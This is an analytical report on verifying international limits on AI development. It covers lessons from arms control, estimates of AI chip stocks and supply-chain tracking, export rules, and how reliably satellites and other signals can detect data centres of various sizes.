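Many analysts think that verification follows once governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can consider how to enforce it. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 cases since the First World War and finds that national limits between rival great powers were more likely to fail. This suggests that political conditions matter, but the comparison doesn't include any feature of the weapons, so it can't show whether technology matters too.

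Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives a more specific political explanation. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that upheaval inside a country makes them more likely. A government that is almost certain its rival would cheat sees no point in a deal. If a change of leadership or public unrest makes it less certain, it may agree to one, but only with strict monitoring. A government that trusts another country may need no formal agreement until similar doubts arise, and then a lightly monitored one is enough. Her 2014 dissertation tested an earlier version of this argument on agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that political volatility made agreements more likely.

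The INF Treaty fits this account too. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were studying President Reagan's political troubles at home. In September 1987 American officials argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Both sides had reason to doubt their old assumptions, and that December they signed the treaty, which included very intrusive inspections.

Political interest alone does not explain well which weapons were limited, because the same governments, with the same rivalries, limited some weapons but not others. The great powers that limited battleships did not limit aircraft, and the two governments that limited missiles did not limit anti-satellite weapons. However, visibility and the number of sites cannot explain two recent breakdowns. Russia suspended New START in 2023, although its missile bases were no harder to inspect than in 2011. Iran had few nuclear sites and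 frequent inspections until the war of 2025.

There is less evidence about the number of sites. Governments accepted inspections of about 5,000 chemical plants and of army units across Europe, so long lists of sites did not prevent agreement when inspectors could visit a small sample. Biology has many sites and no inspectors, but its activities are also unusually hard to distinguish. Neither Vaynman and Volpe nor Wan and colleagues used the number of sites as a variable, so their results do not show its separate effect.

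Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail because military and civilian systems will probably look alike, and inspectors who could tell them apart would learn too much about other weapons and products. Their appendix also rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, but leaves them out of the test because they are not weapons. This prediction applies most clearly to limits on military uses of AI. A limit could also cover civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that in the 1920s and 1930s the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Violations would have been easier to spot, but the ban would have badly damaged their economies. Similarly, a cap on all large AI training runs would not require inspectors to tell military from civilian models, but they would still have to tell forbidden runs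 from permitted computing without learning too many secrets.

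## How many AI chips can be accounted for?

Outside researchers can assign roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity to named companies, but they work from sales figures, and no public list of individual chips exists. Verifiers could start a list of new chips fairly easily, because almost all of them pass through a few plants before reaching customers. Chips already sold would be harder to list, because they are in thousands of buildings and some have changed hands illegally.

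### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip begins as a circuit printed on a silicon wafer in a factory called a fab. The fab cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies, and a packaging plant joins one or more dies to stacks of fast memory. Most people call the finished package a chip. A server maker then mounts several chips on boards with cooling and network links, and the servers go to the data centre's operator.

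Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how few firms control the early stages. The table adds the later ones.

| Stage | Who does it | What verifiers could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines | machines delivered, and where they are |
| Fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | wafers started, working dies |
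| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | memory stacks shipped |
| Packaging | mostly TSMC | finished chips, with serial numbers |
| Server assembly | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and others | chips in each server |
| Sale | five buyers account for about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue | deliveries and resales |
| Use | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts | chips installed, removed or broken |

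The last row is a 2023 estimate by the researchers Pilz and Heim. It covers data centres of every kind, so many of them may hold no AI chips. 0.1 megawatts is enough to power about 100 H100s.

Few sites produce AI chips because advanced fabs are so large and complex that hardly anyone can build one, and because a single plant can supply customers worldwide. But using a chip takes only a building with enough electricity and cooling.

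The packaging plant is probably the best place to start counting, because a packaged chip is complete and can carry an identifying number. At the fab, many dies fail their tests, and companies treat the failure rate as a trade secret, so a fab could pass off some good dies as scrap.

Inspectors can also check the packaging count against other companies' records. Nvidia's B200 chip contains two dies and eight stacks of memory, so 100,000 chips need 200,000 working dies and 800,000 stacks. If the memory makers delivered a million stacks for those chips, 200,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for 25,000 more chips. A government hiding that many would need companies in Taiwan, South Korea and perhaps the United States to falsify their records consistently.

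Before counting chips, verifiers would have to define what counts as one. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped six million processors of its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, he was counting dies, and the number of complete chips was three million.

Chips get harder to count after packaging, because each handover adds another company whose records have to match. A 2023 article estimated that servers Nvidia had assembled itself brought in only about 20 percent of its data centre revenue. Other firms assembled or sold most of the rest, and many chips reach their final owner through distributors.

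### Estimates of who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It works mostly from money. For Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's own commentary, and divides by estimated prices. The number of chips of one model is therefore

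n = R × s / p

where R is the revenue, s the model's share of it and p the average price. If Nvidia earned $10 billion from a model, a price of $25,000 would mean 400,000 chips and a price of $30,000 would mean 333,000.

Epoch AI assigns chips to owners by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, those customers' spending on equipment, and analysts' estimates. It attributes Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group.

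The table gives the result for the end of 2025, in the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies identified by name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

Google had about 5 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 percent of the total.

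Koopmanschap and Barten call these 20.2 million "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure is the best evidence for this. Epoch's sales table lists about 3 million physical chips from Huawei and from Nvidia's models for the Chinese market, with a combined capacity of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20, which it weakened to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, while a B200 counts as 2.5. Worldwide, the two totals happen to be close. The January 2026 version of the table adds up to about 20.7 million physical chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents, with incomplete data for the last quarter of 2025.

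A registry would count chips, but most limits on AI would apply to computing capacity, which varies by chip model. Verifiers therefore need to know the model of each chip as well as the number of chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two for a given chip and quarter, though the total should be more reliable because some of the errors cancel. Epoch's model estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million Huang disclosed. Its estimate for the previous generation was closer, at 4.3 million compared with his 4 million.

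Epoch AI corrected its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million after using figures that Amazon had disclosed (*Changelog*, 2026). In April 2026, it also removed about a million H100-equivalents from the worldwide total because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category.

That one bookkeeping error was about as large as the amount, "on the order of a million", that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained after further tracing. They treat this remainder as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit seems to me reliable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

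Epoch assigns capacity to companies by their share of revenue, so its estimate would not change if one of them had secretly passed 100,000 chips to someone else. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's estimate that the peak capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The January table puts the stock in mid-2025 at about 12.6 million H100-equivalents, so this growth implies roughly 33 million a year later. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same period. Epoch measures this capacity separately because running agents also depends on memory, on how fast chips exchange data and on support for lower-precision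 arithmetic. A count in H100-equivalents is therefore more useful for limiting training than for limiting how widely companies deploy their models.

### What a one percent error could hide

If verifiers could not account for 1 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 202,000 would be missing. At Epoch's price of $25,000 per H100, they would be worth about $5 billion. The same computing power would take about 80,000 B200s, or 1,100 racks of 72.

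An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, the missing chips could together perform 8 × 10^19 operations per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours and 10^27 FLOP in less than five months. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so a 1 percent error could conceal a violation of any of them.

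The next table shows how small the error must be to rule out hidden clusters of different sizes.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Share of 20.2 million | Share of 33 million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 750 | 0.004% | 0.002% |

Plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel cannot keep accounts this accurate, but chips, like sealed fuel assemblies, are easier to count. An inspector can count the chips in a rack exactly and check each serial number against a list. Errors come from the records instead, when a chip breaks, is sent for repair, changes owner or disappears in transit.

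Inspectors could check the records by sampling. If 1 percent of the chips on a registry are not at their recorded locations, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.05 percent are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 6,000. If another 0.5 percent are out of place for innocent reasons, the larger sample would include about 30 of those chips and about three missing ones, and inspectors would have to trace them all.

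Retired chips could be the largest gap in the accounts. Epoch assumes that chips last three to six years, and it does not subtract scrapped chips. If a stock of 20.2 million chips lasted five years and owners retired an equal share each year, they would retire about 4 million annually. Diverting 5 percent of those would supply a hidden cluster of 200,000. Inspectors would therefore have to watch owners destroy old chips, as they once watched missiles being destroyed.

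Plutonium stays usable in weapons for thousands of years, whereas AI chips become obsolete. The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip until 2022, has about a third of the capacity of an H100 and an eighth that of a B200. Dropping such chips from the registry would still be risky, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. A stock of old chips can therefore lose most of its market value and still become more useful for breaking a limit.

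Chips also leave less evidence than enriched uranium does. Inspectors who searched a room that once held chips would probably learn nothing about how many there were or where they went.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that verifiers should mainly track chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. One reason is distributed training, in which several data centres work on the same model. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could stay below a per-site limit and still act, to some extent, as a cluster of 100,000. A registry would show that the same party controlled all of them.

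They also expect secret data centres to be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Chips are closer than data centres to the activity an agreement would regulate. In practice they would monitor both chips and data centres, but they expect the information from the chips to be more reliable.

The case that AI chips can be accounted for is strongest for chips that haven't been made yet. Verifiers would first establish where each chip is, either at the plant or through declarations and inspections, and then monitor it. A registry could require the seller and the buyer to report every transfer separately, so that verifiers could detect a missing delivery from an unmatched report.

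Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections. This gap is strange, because an independent count would be easiest at the few plants at the start of the supply chain.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method and a more technical one for tracking chips after delivery. In the simple method, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

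The technical method is location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

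The owner can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to extract the key and put a copy in a device near the server. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem, and think chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

The method reveals only a chip's approximate location, which helps owners protect secrets. It does not show what the chip is computing. A chip that is switched off, broken or disconnected does not respond. If 1 percent of 20 million chips failed to respond for innocent reasons, verifiers would have 200,000 cases to investigate.

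### Chips outside the count

An agreement that tracked only new chips would miss every chip sold before it began. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners could add a second processor to existing chips to report the chips' location, but owners would do this only for chips they had declared.

The old stock would matter less as total capacity grew. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that existed at the start would make up 38 percent of the total after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three, even if none broke. But if an agreement stopped the production of new chips, the existing ones would remain nearly the whole stock until they wore out. Even if production continued, a hidden cluster would be no less capable because the rest of the world had more chips.

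Smuggling is the best evidence that chips already escape control. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought over 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s into China in 2024, in breach of American export controls. The estimate is very uncertain, but it would be about 4 percent of the 2.7 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold that year. Reports for 2025 describe smuggled shipments worth several billion dollars.

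Epoch doubts that smuggling adds up to the millions of chips China would need to come close to the American companies. That threshold is reasonable for judging export controls, which aim to preserve a lead, but it is too high for an agreement that bans large training runs, because 100,000 H100s in one place could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three days.

China's total AI compute is more uncertain than the smuggling estimate suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad. It says the figure is very unlikely to be accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

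A companion article by ChinaTalk reached the same number by estimating how much computing Chinese companies need, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the result depends heavily on one assumption. The article estimates a need for about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20 percent of all Chinese capacity is in use at any time. Assuming 10 percent instead would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

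Some chips never pass through the tracked supply chain. Epoch estimates that Huawei sold about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to about 530,000 H100s. A registry that depended on Nvidia and its suppliers would miss Huawei's chips, so an agreement would need China's participation or very good intelligence about its fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a fab for the most advanced chips in secret, because it would be too large and complex. Their analysis and Epoch's count both exclude gaming processors and ordinary computer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether someone could use enough of these to break a limit.

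### American tracking and licensing measures

The United States regulates the export of advanced chips, but a licence alone does not show where a chip is a year later. The proposed Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026 with overwhelming support, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version.

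It was still a proposal that autumn. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Bills that Congress has not passed by then lapse, and supporters must reintroduce them.

The act would cover only a minority of the world's chips, because more than 70 percent of AI computing capacity is in the United States and stays there. It would also inform only one side of an agreement between the United States and China. Chinese verifiers would want the same evidence about chips in Texas that American officials want about chips in Malaysia.

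Existing penalties provide some deterrence. According to Mondaq, the maximum civil fine is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal convictions can bring up to 20 years in prison. Suppose a smuggler earns half a shipment's value in profit and would be fined twice its value if caught. By the earlier deterrence formula, smuggling stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 20 percent. Location tracking could raise that chance considerably for chips that have it.

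A separate measure concerns chips that stay abroad legally while Chinese companies use them over the internet. In November 2026, UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the administration was preparing an interim rule. Companies could need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre in any country if the centre can provide computing to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other restricted countries. Exporters and operators would have to check who owns and controls their customers, and existing operators covered by the rule would have 90 days to get a licence.

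The rule would apply above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and roughly 750 H100s would reach the threshold. By Epoch's conversion, about 300 B200s have the same capacity, and they fit in just over four racks.

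The threshold covers networks as well as single data centres, so it is harder to avoid by splitting chips among several buildings. A separate requirement would cover shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States would be exempt from this second requirement.

The interim rule would also formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export limits that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The new rule would give the US government more information about who uses exported chips, but much of that information would come from companies that profit from renting out the chips.

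## How small a data centre can be found from outside?

Unregistered chips still need electricity, and nearly all of it becomes heat that has to leave the building. The cooling equipment is often large enough to see in satellite images. Public research suggests that analysts can usually recognise a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more this way, as long as nobody is trying to hide it. One of 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above. But the 10,000 figure rests largely on one small study, and it changes as chips improve because detection depends on how much power the site uses.

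*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of checking an AI agreement by how much access they require. A search for undeclared data centres has to rely mostly on methods that need little or no access, since a government that has hidden one will not take inspectors there. If verifiers can track all new chips from the factory, they need to search only once, when the agreement starts.

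### What shows on the outside

An AI data centre differs from a warehouse of the same size mainly in the equipment on and around it. Epoch AI looks for three things together. Cooling units appear as rectangles with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. The substation that connects the site to the grid looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables in the United States, but in China it is often inside its own building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

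Documents, construction work and people can also reveal a data centre. It draws nearly the same power day and night, which shows up in the electricity company's records. Building a large one usually takes more than a year and starts with clearing land, which is visible even in free satellite images with ten-metre resolution. The owner also needs permits, such as those for generator exhaust, as well as builders, technicians, suppliers and a lot of money.

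| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | What a satellite can see | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.8 billion | very large halls, a substation, long rows of cooling units | other large data centres |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $380 million | cooling towers or big chillers beside a fairly small building | few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $38 million | a few air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
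| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3.8 million | ordinary air-conditioning units | a large share of commercial buildings |

The power figures are based on one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, as in Koopmanschap and Barten. The costs are calculated from Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power capacity of the computing equipment without its cooling. Epoch uses this estimate for very large sites, so it is only a rough guide to small ones.

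In mid-2024 the world's leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is now near that size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, or about two kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The power per H100-equivalent is high because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than H100s.

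Koopmanschap and Barten expect a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents to have arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. This equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. They therefore call an array of towers beside a small building anomalous. But 3 percent of several million buildings is still more than 100,000, so an analyst also has to consider the size of the array.

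At 1,000 H100-equivalents, standard designs have no cooling towers. They use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that stand on the roof or on a concrete pad, as at many hospitals and hotels. At 100 H100-equivalents, all the equipment fits in a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units look like those of ordinary air conditioning. Visibility therefore drops suddenly somewhere between 10 megawatts and 1 megawatt, rather than in proportion to the number of chips, because the smaller sites have no cooling towers.

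### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from the news, company announcements, databases or social media, and then locates it in satellite images and permit documents. To estimate its capacity, Epoch's staff count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products gives the heat that each unit can remove. The remaining steps are

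IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, and the second overhead accounts for everything in the servers and network besides the AI chips. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in the building's permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

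Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group starts from cooling because it often has little direct information about power. Once it has estimated power, it can work out computing capacity and cost.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the estimate, but Epoch's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values it could find. That range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch more cautiously expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

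The estimate also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch also usually has to infer the type of chip from who owns the site and when it opened, which adds error to the chip count even if the power estimate is right.

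At its launch in November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten still use the outdated 15 percent figure. On 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated its coverage at 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. By late November, the database listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of 157 megawatts.

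The other half of the world's capacity may be missing from Epoch's data for reasons other than being hard to see. Epoch gives priority to large sites, has looked mostly in the United States, and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. However, it warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold significant computing capacity.

### Recognising a site and finding one

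The Federation of American Scientists followed two sites whose locations it already knew, so its study can't be used to calculate a detection rate. One was a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that Khazna was building with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

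The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had said that one substation there would supply 150 megawatts. Another looked about the same size in the images, which suggested a further 150 megawatts, and the utility later announced a matching figure. Epoch's estimates for the whole site ranged more widely, from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines, while the available permits covered 15.

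These cases show that analysts can use images to check what an owner says about a known site. The Federation is much more doubtful about discovering sites. It considered only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and says that analysts may be unable to identify even very large data centres from scratch because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch's experience is somewhat more encouraging, although its staff already knew which county to search. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found them by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

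Monitors searching a whole country would need software to sort through images of every building. The Federation considers such software mostly conceptual so far, though the researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier for data centres in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

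Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites were in the sample, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If the classifier recognised ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With 30 out of 30, it could be about 10 percent. They also give no false-alarm rate, and even a rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million buildings that are not data centres.

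Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. They based this on the classifier and the engineering of cooling systems, and they acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at this size, but smaller facilities may also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

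The classifier missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, but four sites are too few to locate its limit precisely. A classifier that recognised half of all such sites would still miss four out of four about 6 percent of the time. The largest of the four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The argument from cooling, which does not depend on the classifier, suggests a limit of roughly 5 to 10 megawatts.

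Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion can be reconciled with the Federation's doubts. A classifier that recognises every large data centre in a set of test images is still a poor way to search a country if it also flags thousands of factories. "Mostly detectable" is a fair description if somebody can check the flagged buildings, but it is probably too optimistic for satellites alone.

Thermal images could help with verification because they show whether a building is giving off heat. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that takes them at a resolution of 3.5 metres. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu also plans a group of satellites that could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. Heat shows that a site is running but not that it is a data centre, since steelworks and cement kilns, which SatVu also wants to monitor, give off heat too.

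### More candidates and weaker signs

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates for the number of data centres a search would have to consider. Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, which is between 8 and 90 times as many.

The first estimate looks low. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023. The Chinese categories may not match the 10-megawatt threshold, but Pilz and Heim warned that they had probably missed Chinese sites and companies' private data centres. The second estimate fits better with newer data. A database from the market analysts 451 Research lists over 13,000 data centres in 130 countries, including some that mine cryptocurrency.

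Electricity records bring in many more candidates, because other businesses also use power around the clock. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt load but could not tell from its size what it was for. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run day and night. At 1 megawatt, the candidates include cold stores, telephone exchanges and large hospitals. The United States alone has millions of commercial customers with loads of around 0.1 megawatts.

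A lower compute threshold therefore both increases the number of candidates and weakens the signature. Suppose that at 10 megawatts there are 1,000 candidates and analysts can settle nine out of ten cases from satellite images. Inspectors would have to visit the other 100. If at 1 megawatt there are 20,000 candidates and analysts can settle only half the cases, inspectors would have to visit 10,000. Having 20 times as many candidates would then mean 100 times as many visits. These shares are invented, and the real ones could be higher or lower, but the two effects multiply whatever their size.

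### Hidden sites and people who know about them

This section has so far assumed that the owner is not hiding the data centre. Concealment makes detection less certain at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they conclude that verifiers could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. Public research is unlikely to settle the question, because the agencies with the most experience of finding hidden facilities do not publish how often they succeed.

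Some methods also need help from the country being searched. Satellites can search a country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and monitors can read electricity records only if the utility cooperates. Aircraft and electricity records are therefore more useful when a government wants to find a company's undeclared site than when the government runs the site itself.

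A building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions can also give a site away, but only to sensors close by, so they can confirm a suspicion but not replace a search. Intercepted communications probably help less than one might expect, because most of the data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre.

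Documents can reveal much about projects that nobody is trying to hide. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Strider identified 856 organisations involved and a projected capacity of more than 750 EFLOPS, compared with an official target of 105 EFLOPS for 2025. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. Many of these projects may never reach their announced size, so verifiers would also need images of what the owners had built.

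An insider can identify a building that no sensor would pick out, as defectors did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five include whistleblower protection.

The chance that an insider exposes a site depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. A site known to 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, and a site known to 20 people an 18 percent chance. In reality people influence each other, and the chance depends on what happens to those who speak up and whether they can reach somebody abroad. Smaller data centres employ fewer people and leave fewer records, so insiders become a less reliable source as sites shrink. But this decline is more gradual than the decline in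 the visibility of cooling equipment, and insiders may be the best source available for sites of around 1 megawatt.

### What ten megawatts can compute

Satellites and utilities can measure signs of power use, but an agreement would limit computing, and the amount of computing per megawatt varies a lot. The table applies the ratios at several real sites to a data centre with 10 megawatts of IT power, using Epoch AI's estimates, including those in its *Google Omaha*.

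| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capacity of 10 MW at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 4,800 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 7,900 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 8,400 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 11,800 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 22,900 |

A detection limit of 10 megawatts would correspond today to roughly 5,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips. With as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a site with almost 23,000 could stay below the limit.

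The record sites show a similar trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months and its computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt doubles about every 23 months, though this figure is rough because the record sites use different chips. If it holds, 10,000 H100-equivalents that need 10 megawatts now will need about 5 megawatts in two years and 2.5 in four. At 2.5 megawatts, they would be in the range where Clymer's classifier found nothing.

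At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A 10-megawatt site with Omaha's projected ratio would need less than 13 days. Better algorithms make the problem worse. However, Epoch expects that buildings without visible cooling, like Amazon's, will become less viable as operators pack more power into each rack, which would help verifiers a little.

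### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and, at every step, exchange updates to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This takes very fast connections, so companies put the chips close together. Newer methods exchange updates less often or compress them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a method from Google DeepMind that uses bandwidth about 100 times more efficiently when training across separate data centres.

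Twenty separate groups of chips trained a later model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. The groups exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them to 1/146 of their full size. At four bytes per parameter, a full update is 288 gigabytes, so a compressed one is about 2 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry that in 16 seconds.

This does not show that somebody could train a leading model on scattered small sites. Covenant-72B is about as capable as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much the compression worsened the model. A leading model would also require many more groups of chips, perhaps thousands, and little research has tested how well such methods work at that scale.

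Companies already connect large sites. *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, and cites Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples. These campuses are easy to see, but satellite images cannot show which sites are working together.

Spreading a run over smaller sites gives verifiers more places to find but makes each one harder to notice. Suppose verifiers have a 90 percent chance of finding one site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. If its owner divides it into ten sites of 1,000 and each has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 65 percent. If each has a 2 percent chance, it is 18 percent. The more steeply visibility drops below 10 megawatts, the more the owner gains from splitting.

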